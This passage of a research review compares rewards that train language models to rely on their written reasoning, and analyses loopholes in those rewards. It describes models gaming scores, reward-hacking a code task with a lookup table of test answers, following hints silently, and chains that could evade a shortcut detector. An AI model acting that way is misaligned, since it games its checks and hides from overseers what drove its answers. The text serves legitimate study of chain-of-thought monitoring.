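These results may differ from those of Yu and colleagues because the models started with different chains and had different length limits. Yu and colleagues found that the CIR bonus made concrete steps more common and that longer chains tended to have higher CIR. Their models often started with chains that were too short or vague to affect the answer, and could write at most 1,024 tokens. Gemma's chains were already long, and its limit was 4,096 tokens. CIR rewards adding steps before the answer is settled and cutting text after that point, so the same bonus could lengthen one model's chains and shorten another's.

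There are two reasons to be cautious about the comparison with reordering. First, the older bonuses had a weight of 1, while the reordering bonus had a weight of 0.3 and used ranks, so the older ones may have distorted the chains partly because they were larger. Second, the short chains look better on another measure in the same paper, in which a second judge checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers was itself correct. With one attempt per question, the early-answering model got 33.6% of questions right, and the judge accepted the reasoning behind 48% of those correct answers (16.2% of all questions). It accepted 43% for the outcome reward and 42% for reordering. The early-answering model may have solved easier puzzles, but its correct answers don't seem to have had worse reasoning behind them.

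Adding a reward for sufficiency partly reversed the shortening. With both bonuses, mean length rose from 316 to 1,376 tokens for CIR and from 350 to 805 for early answering. The median for CIR was 607, so a minority of very long chains accounts for much of the increase in its mean.

### Changes in confidence

A model can also raise some scores by becoming more confident. Language models compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and convert these scores into probabilities. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question leads the other by 2 after the full chain, but trails it by 1 when someone alters a step. If training doubles all the logits, the model gives the same answers as before, but the measured effect of the alteration grows:

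| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the full chain | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Probability after the altered chain | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability drop (nats) | 1.19 | 2.11 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.21 | 0.46 |

Ye and colleagues point out that raw sensitivity scores are hard to compare across models because models differ in baseline confidence. They divide the change in the correct answer's lead by its original lead, which gives 150% in both columns. They also divide each lead by the typical spread of the model's logits, but the spread cancels in the ratio.

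Ye and colleagues' measure would create a different loophole if someone used it as a reward. It divides the fall in the answer's lead by the original lead, so a fall from 2 to 1 scores 50%, while an equal fall from 0.1 to −0.9 scores 1,000%. The model could therefore raise its score by becoming less sure of its answer after the intact chain. Ye and colleagues exclude leads close to zero, but their cutoff is one millionth, so a lead of 0.1 would still count.

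Truncation rewards could also make shortcuts harder to detect. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how certain a model was of its answer after each reasoning step. The experiments used hints in the prompt, question numbers that secretly matched the answers, and a faulty grader that accepted any number divisible by 5. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed only because of the hint or the fault. The model tended to become confident early in shortcut responses and more gradually in the others.

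For a small Qwen model on mathematics, a detector based on this difference scored 0.78 with explicit hints and 0.87 with the hidden pattern, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because a CIR bonus rewards low confidence at early cuts, a model trained on it might learn to be uncertain when its reasoning stops early while still using the shortcut in full responses. The detector would then miss the shortcut.

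### Follow a planted error or repair it?

A reward based on Lanham and colleagues' error-insertion test credits a model that continues Maya's faulty line "20 − 8 = 13" with "13 + 5 = 18", but not one that corrects the line and answers 17.

After training with this reward, Gemma computed an expression in 31% of its steps on Countdown, a puzzle where given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The figure was 80% with the outcome reward alone and 74% with the reordering reward. Yu, Chen and colleagues treat these expressions as a sign of exploration. The share of chains with words such as "wait" or "actually" also fell, from 18% to 12%. This is weaker evidence that the model corrected itself less, because the chains were also much shorter and the model had fewer chances to use such words.

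The training affects self-correction indirectly, by favouring original chains that make a later error hard to notice, for example because they contain no checks and never state a number twice. GRPO updates the model on its original response and uses the continuation after the planted error only to compute the bonus, so it doesn't directly teach the model to write "13 + 5 = 18".

Whether repairing the error is good reasoning depends on how the model does it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed numbers in correct solutions to arithmetic word problems and had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B continue them. They called a recovery faithful if the model pointed out the error, and unfaithful if it reached the right answer without mentioning it.

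All three models recovered more often when the planted number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error made open recoveries more common and silent ones less common. In the other two models, most of the increase came from silent recoveries. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes made open recovery more common in all three. The two kinds of recovery therefore respond differently to the same change, but an error-insertion score does not distinguish between them.

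GPT-4 recovered most often when the planted error was a miscopy of an earlier number, less often when it was a new miscalculation, and least often when the same wrong number appeared twice. In the first case, the model can find the right number by looking back at the question or its earlier reasoning, which is a sensible use of the text but lowers the score.

A model that followed every error in its written reasoning would show strong dependence on that reasoning, but it would be unreliable. With open repair, the answer still follows from the written reasoning, and a reader can see where the reasoning changed. Silent repair is the problem, because the model's answer differs from the one its written reasoning supports. A better reward would penalise only silent repair, but this requires a reliable way to distinguish it from open repair. Yee and colleagues labelled the responses by hand because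 they could not get a language model to do it accurately.

*Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* by Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), which Jia and colleagues cite, addresses the more general question of when optimising reasoning text helps or harms monitoring. In the terms of its title, an error-insertion bonus is in conflict with the outcome reward whenever noticing a mistake would lead to the right answer. A truncation bonus is in conflict with the outcome reward when checks improve accuracy, but it is aligned with that reward when the model needs to write out more steps before it can answer.

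### Steps that repeat each other

Redundancy causes a similar problem for deletion tests. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) deleted single steps from chains by four models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. At every level of difficulty, more than 90% of the steps could be deleted individually without changing the answer that a judge model produced. Because the judge was a separate model, this result mainly shows what a reader of the chain needs to reach the same answer.

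Basu and Chakraborty report that DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 55 points when it wrote out its reasoning, but removing one sentence of that reasoning changed only 3.6% of its answers. The model evidently needed some written reasoning but rarely depended on any particular sentence.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, try to account for this by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small numerical errors in all of them. They then have the model answer immediately. Suppose Maya's chain says "20 − 8 = 12" and then "She has 12 left." With invented probabilities, the test of the second line might look like this:

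| Number in the first line | Number in the second line | Probability of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.88 |
| 13 | 12 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 13 | 0.10 |

Changing the second line lowers the probability by only 0.02 when the first line is intact, but by 0.50 when the first line contains an error. Zhao and colleagues average the sizes of the two effects, so the second line scores 0.26. If they had tested only the intact chain, the line would have scored 0.02 and seemed almost useless.

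Even so, nearly 60% of steps by Qwen3.6-35B and over 30% by Kimi-K2.6 scored close to zero (0.005 or less) on MATH. Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once from chains by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Accuracy mostly held up when they removed the lower-scoring half, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps. Removing many steps together gives better evidence that they are unnecessary than removing them one at a time, because if a chain states a fact twice, each copy can look unnecessary even when the model needs one of them.

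Rewarding necessary steps also rewards removing repetition, even when the repetition is useful. If Maya's chain ends with the check "17 − 5 + 8 = 20", deleting that line won't change the answer. Leaving it out raises the share of necessary steps, but it also removes a check for the reader and a chance for the model to catch a mistake.

### Reordering as a reward

Yu, Chen and colleagues designed their reward to avoid these incentives. With each non-empty line counted as a step, the score for a chain $s$ is

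$$F = \ell(s) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(s_1) + \ell(s_2)\big]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two reordered chains and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the frozen copy gives the original answer.

To check that an order differs enough from the original, they use Kendall's rank correlation,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of lines that keep their relative order and $D$ the number that swap. It is 1 for the original order and −1 for the reverse. They accept an order only if $\tau$ is at most 0.3. For four lines, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 swaps two of the six pairs, so $\tau$ is 0.33 and they reject it. The order 4, 1, 2, 3 swaps three pairs, so $\tau$ is 0 and they accept it. If 200 draws all fail, they use the one with the lowest $\tau$.

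They then rank the correct responses to each question by $F$. If there are $n$ of them, the response with rank $k$, counting up from the lowest score, receives a bonus of

$$0.3\left(\frac{2(k-1)}{n-1} - 1\right)$$

The table shows how this works when four of eight responses are correct. It uses invented scores and omits the small reward for correct formatting, which would be the same for all eight.

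| Response | Score F | Bonus | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.53 |
| Correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.14 |
| Correct | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Correct | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| Four wrong responses | not ranked | 0 | 0 | −0.95 each |

Without the bonus, every correct response would have an advantage of 1 and every wrong one −1. Training with the bonus still reinforces every correct response, but it reinforces the first about four times as strongly as the last.

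The bonus has more influence when all eight responses are correct, because their outcome rewards are equal and only the ranks distinguish them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight of 0.3, so the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 even if the scores are almost identical. On easy questions, the model may mostly learn from chance differences between random orders.

Scoring with a frozen copy prevents the trained model from raising its score by becoming more confident, but it doesn't measure how much that model relies on its own reasoning. Jia and colleagues note that a similar measure of theirs can also be too low, since the reference model may be able to solve a question without the chain even when the evaluated model used its reasoning. Yu, Chen and colleagues support their reward with results on accuracy, reasoning quality and hint acknowledgment, none of which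 directly tests whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning. They could have applied the truncation test to the trained models.

Reordering also doesn't detect whether the model uses independent steps, because their order doesn't matter. Every result stays in the text, so the model may copy the answer from the original last line, wherever it has moved. When Basu and Chakraborty shuffled DeepSeek-V3.2's sentences on GSM8K, only 2.7% of answers changed, even though the model needed written reasoning on this dataset.

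A model could also exploit the reordering score by replacing numbers with references like "that". Unlike "12 + 5 = 17", "Add 5 to that" makes little sense before the line it refers to. Such wording could also make the reasoning harder to follow. Yu, Chen and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and their finding that 74% of chains derived the answer suggests that it wasn't common.

### Which models admit to following a hint?

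Yu, Chen and colleagues also gave each model hints that pointed to wrong answers. They used open-ended questions from 27 datasets and counted only cases where a model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. The hints came from the grading code, the user, the question's metadata or supposed unauthorised access. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the chain acknowledged the hint's influence. A stricter check required the chain to name the hint's source or the hinted answer.

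| Training | Acknowledged, judge (%) | Acknowledged, strict check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 12.1 |
| Outcome reward | 18.8 | 13.3 |
| Early answering | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| CIR | 10.7 | 7.2 |
| Error insertion | 16.1 | 10.6 |
| Sufficiency (SR) | 13.3 | 8.3 |
| Reordering | 34.0 | 26.0 |

Short chains leave less room to mention a hint, which may explain the low rates for early answering and CIR. Length can't explain the result for reordering, because its chains were slightly shorter than those from training on outcomes alone.

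Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more likely to write down what influenced it. But the other rewards for dependence lowered acknowledgment. If this explanation is right, those rewards must have either failed to increase reliance or had side effects that outweighed the increase.

One of their examples shows that a model can disclose a hint's influence without making better use of its reasoning. The problem was to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips, and the metadata gave the wrong answer 0.24609375. The model trained on error insertion set up the right product but reported the hinted number as its result. The model trained on reordering correctly calculated 0.234375, noted that the metadata gave a different value, said it would recalculate to match, and then also gave the hinted answer. Its chain lets a reader see why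 the answer changed, but the model still abandoned a correct calculation.

The model also seems to have followed hints silently more often after training, even though it acknowledged them at a higher rate. The model trained on reordering followed hints in 21.8% of cases, compared with 10.6% for the untrained model. Multiplying these averages by the share of cases in which each model didn't acknowledge the hint suggests that silent hint-following rose from 8% to about 14%.

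Hase and Potts reward disclosure more directly. A model could exploit this by mentioning the hint every time, whether or not it mattered, so they penalise chains that wrongly claim a hint's influence. They evaluate monitors by the geometric mean of two rates, the share of hint-driven answers a monitor identifies and the share of other answers it correctly classifies as not hint-driven. A monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would therefore score zero. Their training raised this measure by about 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, but the gains did not carry over to hints that argued *against* an option.

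### Changing the gradient instead of the reward

Jia and colleagues found that removing the reasoning can also give a misleading comparison between models. They blocked the answer tokens from drawing on the chain of thought and measured the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with and without the block. They tested Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. The divergence was higher for DeepSeek, even though only 54.3% of its chains acknowledged the hint, compared with 89.4% of Qwen's.

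They conclude that the measure ranked the models in the wrong order. This conclusion assumes that the model that discloses more also depends more on its reasoning, although their own framework treats disclosure and dependence as separate. Qwen may have disclosed more but depended less on its reasoning. With only two models, a measure has an even chance of matching the expected order by luck, so the result doesn't show that their alternative measures are better.

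Those alternatives use gradients, which show how strongly small changes to each token's representation would affect the answer. Jia and colleagues add up this sensitivity over the reasoning tokens and divide it by the total for the question, reasoning and answer. This share can rise just because the reasoning is longer. If every token is equally influential and the question has 100 tokens, 100 reasoning tokens account for half the combined sensitivity of the question and reasoning, and 300 account for three quarters.

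The training methods keep the outcome reward and change how the model learns from it. In the most consistent method, CoT Gradient, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. Other versions block the connection from the question to the answer during the update, or disturb the model's representation of the question. None of these methods adds a bonus for the answer's dependence on the reasoning, so there is no dependence score that the model could raise by writing less or correcting fewer errors.

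Jia and colleagues first tried this on their arithmetic task with the professor's guess. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught Gemma-3-1B to follow the guess while rarely mentioning it, and all four methods raised the rate of mentions. But a chain counted as mentioning the guess if it contained the guessed number, so a false derivation that ended in that number also counted. In a more convincing test, they changed the guessed number either in the question or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, the number in the question increasingly had the larger effect. After CoT Gradient and the two methods that block connections, the number in the chain had an equal or larger effect.

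In a code-repair task, the model could earn the reward by storing the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of fixing the program. Models learned to do this under every method, and passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. The chain of thought usually revealed the lookup table after training with CoT Gradient, but almost never did after ordinary training.

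## What do these methods cost in accuracy and behaviour?

A model that starts to rely on its reasoning could become more accurate if it used to ignore good reasoning, or less accurate if it used to ignore bad reasoning. The table compares each method with a model trained differently. The ± figures are standard errors over four runs for FRIT, and standard deviations over three training runs for counterfactual sensitivity regularization (the "regularizer").

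| Method and model | Task | Comparison model's training | Comparison accuracy (%) | Accuracy with the method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRODO, several small models | four question sets | fine-tuning on correct chains | – | 2 to 3 points higher |
| FRIT, Mistral-7B | GSM8K | none | 35.0 ± 0.8 | 42.6 ± 1.1 |
| FRIT, Mistral-7B | SVAMP | none | 82.0 ± 1.4 | 82.2 ± 1.4 |
| FRIT, Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | none | 27.4 ± 1.0 | 29.8 ± 1.0 |
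| FRIT, Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | none | 91.4 ± 1.0 | 96.0 ± 0.5 |
| FRIT, Qwen3-8B | SVAMP | none | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
| FRIT, Qwen3-8B | StrategyQA | none | 44.0 ± 7.5 | 50.0 ± 7.5 |
| LIFT, Mistral-7B | GSM8K | fine-tuning on answers only | 50 | 41 |
| LIFT, Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | fine-tuning on answers only | 77 | 84 |
| Regularizer, Llama-2-13B | GSM8K | ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 ± 0.8 | 80.5 ± 0.6 |
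| Regularizer, Llama-2-13B | HotpotQA | ordinary fine-tuning | 78.1 ± 1.1 | 77.2 ± 0.8 |
| Regularizer, Llama-2-13B | ProofWriter | ordinary fine-tuning | 76.8 ± 1.2 | 76.1 ± 0.9 |
| Regularizer, Llama-2-13B | PubMedQA (biomedical) | ordinary fine-tuning | 70.8 ± 1.2 | 70.1 ± 0.9 |
| CIR reward, Qwen2.5-3B | ReasoningGym puzzles | outcome reward | – | about the same |

### What the baselines had learned

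FRODO and its main baseline trained on the same correct chains from GPT-3. But Paul and colleagues also gave FRODO two counterfactual chains per training question, so some of its gain may come from the extra data. FRODO also beat fine-tuning by 2.6 points on datasets it wasn't trained on. It did better than Rainier and Crystal too, two earlier methods that used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the chains.

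FRIT trains models on reasoning chains for questions from the benchmarks' own training sets, but its baseline is the original model with four worked examples in the prompt. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because the models' reasoning became more faithful, but training on similar questions is a simpler explanation. Qwen3-8B gained 4.6 points on GSM8K even though its share of causally important steps hardly changed.

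Four of FRIT's six gains are also smaller than two standard errors. StrategyQA questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, but Mistral scored 27.4%, probably because many replies contained no answer that the software could match. If training made answers easier to match, measured accuracy would rise even if the reasoning was no better.

*LIFT* describes its changes in accuracy as not significant, but this is doubtful for Mistral-7B, which lost 9 points on GSM8K and gained 7 on StrategyQA. The evaluations used 300 to 480 questions per dataset, so each score has a standard error of about 2 to 3 points. If we treat the two models' scores as independent, the loss is 2.2 to 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, and the gain is 2.2 to 2.7 times. The loss and gain would partly cancel in an average.

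With the regularizer, accuracy fell on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Each fall is within the variation between training runs, but together they suggest a small real loss of accuracy, if the published figures are reliable. Akter and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on correct steps written by people. This gave the highest accuracy on GSM8K (82.1%), but the resulting model was much less sensitive to edits than the one trained with the regularizer.

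The comparison for the CIR reward is the best controlled, because both models had the same starting point, tasks and reinforcement learning, and differed only in the bonus. To check the result, Yu and colleagues trained three more models with a weight of 0.8 on the bonus and sampled eight answers per question. Final accuracy again matched that of training on outcomes alone, but the models with the bonus learned more slowly at first and were behind at step 30. The SR reward was not tested with repeated runs because of the cost of calls to the second model.

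### Why accuracy can rise or fall

Suppose a share $c$ of a model's chains lead to the right answer if followed. The model overrides one of these good chains with a wrong answer with probability $o$, and rescues a bad chain by answering correctly anyway with probability $r$. Its accuracy is

$$A = c(1 - o) + (1 - c)\,r$$

A model that always followed its chain would have an accuracy of $c$. Complete dependence therefore changes accuracy by

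$$c\,o - (1 - c)\,r$$

as long as the chains themselves stay the same. If 80% of chains are good and the model overrides 5% of those but rescues 40% of the bad ones, complete dependence lowers accuracy from 84% to 80%. If it rescues only 10% of the bad ones, accuracy rises from 78% to 80%.

Making the answer depend on the chain should therefore reduce accuracy most where models are good at recovering from errors in the chain. Jia and Mu found that models usually recovered from planted errors in easy mathematics, although they may be worse at catching their own errors.

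Training can also change $c$, which probably matters more. FRODO trains one model to write better chains and another to follow them, so it can gain accuracy in a way the regularizer can't. LIFT trains models to continue from irrelevant facts, which may make their own chains worse. That would reduce accuracy more in arithmetic, where one wrong number usually makes the answer wrong, than on yes-or-no questions.

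### One model, several rewards

Yu, Chen and colleagues compare the rewards more directly in their experiments with Gemma-3-4B. They tested on five kinds of unseen puzzle, including Countdown, logic circuits and puzzles about who is lying. They chose puzzles on which the untrained model was more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the results may not apply to tasks where reasoning doesn't help.

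The first three columns of results are for models trained on both relationship puzzles and number grids. The last two are for models trained on number grids alone or on five kinds of game.

| Reward | Trained puzzles (%) | Unseen puzzles, 500 questions (%) | Unseen puzzles, 2,500 questions (%) | Unseen, after number grids only (%) | Unseen, after five games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0 | 37.0 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
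| Outcome | 34.5 | 41.8 | 43.6 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Outcome and early answering | 33.0 | 34.2 | 34.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Outcome and CIR | 32.5 | 34.2 | 35.4 | 43.4 | 39.2 |
| Outcome and error insertion | 34.5 | 43.0 | 41.9 | 33.8 | 38.4 |
| Outcome and SR | 31.0 | 43.8 | 40.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Outcome and reordering | 34.5 | 46.8 | 44.9 | 45.0 | 41.0 |

On new questions of the kinds used in training, models trained with the different rewards were about equally accurate. This agrees with the finding of Yu and colleagues, who also tested models on the tasks they were trained on. On unseen kinds of puzzle, the models trained with the early-answering and CIR bonuses were less accurate than the untrained model. These bonuses had also shortened the chains of thought, and the shorter chains may have been enough for familiar puzzles but not for new ones.

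Length can't be the whole explanation, though. The model trained with error insertion wrote chains less than half as long as the outcome-only model's and was about as accurate. Adding the SR reward made chains longer in all three combinations that Yu, Chen and colleagues tried, but accuracy rose only with CIR (from 34.2% to 38.2%) and early answering (from 34.2% to 36.6%), and fell with error insertion (from 43.0% to 39.6%).

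Reordering's advantage over the outcome reward is uncertain, despite its score of 46.8%. It led by 5.0 points on 500 questions, where the difference has a standard error of about 3 points. On 2,500 questions, the lead shrank to 1.3 points, less than one standard error. Error insertion and SR went from slightly ahead of the outcome reward to slightly behind it. Early answering and CIR were still behind on the larger test, by 8 to 9 points.

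A larger test on easier and harder versions of the puzzles gives reordering somewhat better support. Averaged over five difficulty levels with 2,500 questions each, it scored 40.2%, compared with 38.5% for the outcome reward. Reordering led by 3.0 points at the easiest level and 4.1 at the hardest, but trailed by 1.2 at the second-hardest. The test therefore does not clearly show that its advantage grows on harder problems, as Yu, Chen and colleagues argue it does because models need their reasoning more there.

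The choice of training puzzles mattered as much as the choice of reward. Trained on number grids alone, the CIR model scored 43.4% on unseen puzzles, 4.2 points more than the outcome-only model. When relationship puzzles were added to the training data, the outcome-only model scored higher. Models trained on five games, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, scored within 2.6 points of each other across all the rewards. The published comparison doesn't include repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of this variation is due to the puzzles rather than chance.

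### Unequal weights

The reordering bonus had a smaller weight than the others (0.3 against 1.0) and used ranks instead of raw scores. Yu, Chen and colleagues varied these choices for three of the rewards. The table shows accuracy on unseen puzzles, averaged over five difficulty levels of 500 questions each. Accuracy with the outcome reward alone was 38.0%.

| Bonus | Ranks, weight 0.3 (%) | Ranks, weight 1.0 (%) | Raw scores, weight 0.3 (%) | Raw scores, weight 1.0 (%) |
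|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 41.3 | 39.8 | not tested | 34.5 |
| CIR | 34.1 | 34.0 | not tested | 30.2 |
| Error insertion | not tested | not tested | 36.3 | 36.7 |

Reordering beat CIR by 4 to 7 points when both used the same design, so the gap isn't due to the weights. With raw scores, reordering did worse than the outcome reward alone. Switching to ranks raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, which put it ahead of the outcome reward.

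The weight also affects the comparison with the other bonuses. At the default difficulty, reordering with ranks and a weight of 1.0 scored 43.4%, almost the same as error insertion (43.0%) and SR (43.8%). Early answering and SR might also have done better with a smaller weight, but the experiments didn't test this. SR may have been at a further disadvantage because its second model was a frozen Gemma-3-4B, which is weaker than the GPT-4o-mini that Yu and colleagues used.

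### Several attempts at each question

A model can become more accurate on a single attempt without becoming able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. To check for this, Yu, Chen and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses per question and counted a question as solved if at least one was correct. A stricter version also required a small DeepSeek-R1 model to judge that response's reasoning correct.

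| Reward | Solved in 1 attempt (%) | Solved in 128 attempts (%) | Solved in 128 with correct reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0 | 89.5 | 50.5 |
| Outcome | 44.2 | 87.6 | 52.0 |
| Outcome and early answering | 33.6 | 77.2 | 52.8 |
| Outcome and CIR | 34.0 | 75.7 | 50.1 |
| Outcome and error insertion | 41.4 | 86.8 | 52.2 |
| Outcome and SR | 40.9 | 86.9 | 48.6 |
| Outcome and reordering | 45.8 | 89.4 | 53.2 |

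With 128 attempts at each question, the untrained model solved slightly more questions than any trained model. Training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already solve occasionally.

Early answering and CIR solved 10 to 12 percentage points fewer questions than the outcome reward, but this gap nearly disappears when the reasoning must also be correct. Most of the outcome reward's extra correct answers therefore came with faulty reasoning, and some may have been lucky guesses. A puzzle about whether each of two people is a liar has only four possible answers, so a model that varies its guesses will almost certainly find the right one in 128 attempts.

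The researchers repeated part of the comparison with Gemma-3-12B, using the outcome reward alone or with error insertion or reordering:

| Reward | Accuracy, default difficulty (%) | Average over five difficulties (%) | Solved in 32 attempts (%) | Solved in 32 with correct reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 56.4 | 50.6 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Outcome and error insertion | 54.6 | 48.9 | 92.0 | 70.0 |
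| Outcome and reordering | 58.4 | 53.6 | 93.0 | 70.0 |

Reordering again had the highest average accuracy, although it was 1.4 points behind the outcome reward on the hardest puzzles. Over repeated attempts, error insertion did almost as well as reordering and much better than the outcome reward. The harm it did to the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning may therefore not carry over to the larger model, at least by this measure.

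### Following hints and answering the unanswerable

Rewards for dependence can also change how a model responds to misleading or impossible questions. Yu, Chen and colleagues measured sycophancy as how often models followed hints toward wrong answers. They also measured refusal, using three sets of questions that test whether a model declines when it can't know the answer.

| Reward | Hints followed (%) | AbstentionBench: refused (%) | Impossible Test: refused (%) | SelfAware: refused (%) |
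|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.6 | 70.2 | 11.3 | 51.3 |
| Outcome | 13.9 | 68.7 | 7.6 | 50.7 |
| Outcome and early answering | 15.4 | 67.8 | 7.0 | 48.6 |
| Outcome and CIR | 19.1 | 67.1 | 5.8 | 46.1 |
| Outcome and error insertion | 15.9 | 68.0 | 6.7 | 48.8 |
| Outcome and SR | 10.6 | 68.7 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
| Outcome and reordering | 21.8 | 64.9 | 4.0 | 47.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the outcome reward accounts for about half of the fall in refusals on the Impossible Test, and for a smaller share on the other two sets. Every training puzzle had an answer, so a model that declined to answer never earned the reward.

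All four bonuses for dependence made the model follow more hints than the outcome reward alone did, but SR, which rewards sufficiency, did not. This fits Yu, Chen and colleagues' explanation that a model that relies more on its reasoning is more easily led by whatever enters that reasoning. Such a model may also write down an answer to an impossible question while reasoning and then repeat it in its final response.

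They suggest that this may be unavoidable when a reward accurately targets dependence. But they also argue that models raise their CIR by leaving out useful information, and CIR still had the second-highest rate of hint-following and the lowest refusal rate on SelfAware. Either CIR did increase dependence, or these side effects can arise without an increase in dependence. The experiment didn't test dependence directly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

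Evidence from existing models is also weak. Basu and Chakraborty found that models whose answers depended more on individual steps tended to be more sycophantic, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across 11 models. The p-value was 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain the pattern. The models also differ in many other ways, and their dependence scores are averages over different sets of two to six tasks. Phi-4-reasoning had a higher dependence score than DeepSeek-R1 (0.71 against 0.62) but agreed with wrong answers far less often (8.2% against 21.6%).

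Their sycophancy test also differs from the hint test. They showed a model its own reasoning followed by a wrong answer and asked whether it agreed with the answer. A model that relied on its reasoning should disagree, because the reasoning doesn't support the answer. If the correlation is real, it may therefore reflect a general tendency to go along with the prompt rather than reliance on the model's own reasoning.

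### Reported computing costs

The published training costs are hard to compare, because they involve different models, hardware and amounts of data. The table gives total GPU-hours.

| Method | Model and data | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRIT | Mistral-7B, 1,440 questions | – | about 40 GPU-hours |
| FRIT | Qwen3-8B, 1,440 questions | – | about 96 GPU-hours |
| LIFT | Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B, 1,000 examples | – | about 24 GPU-hours |
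| LIFT | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 examples | – | about 10 GPU-hours |
| Regularizer, efficient version | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 135 GPU-hours | 147 GPU-hours |
| Regularizer, full version | Llama-2-13B, GSM8K | 135 GPU-hours | 259 GPU-hours |
| Regularizer, efficient version | Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 267 GPU-hours | 289 GPU-hours |
| Regularizer, full version | Llama-2-13B, HotpotQA | 267 GPU-hours | 521 GPU-hours |

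For Qwen3-8B, FRIT used about 4 GPU-minutes per question and LIFT about 1.4, though on different GPUs. LIFT avoids FRIT's repeated rewriting of steps. Swaroop and colleagues also needed 4 to 5 hours to evaluate each model on each dataset with LIFT's tests, and they estimate that repeating all their LIFT experiments would take about 100 GPU-hours.

In experiments by Akter and colleagues, the efficient version of the regularizer scored only about one point lower on sensitivity than the full version. Training with the regularizer took Basu and Chakraborty 4.6 times as long as ordinary GRPO. One extra pass over a finished chain should add much less time, so they may have used a less efficient implementation.

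Rewards that shorten chains also let the trained model run with less compute. Error insertion did this with little change in accuracy, while early answering and CIR reduced compute further but lowered accuracy on unseen puzzles.
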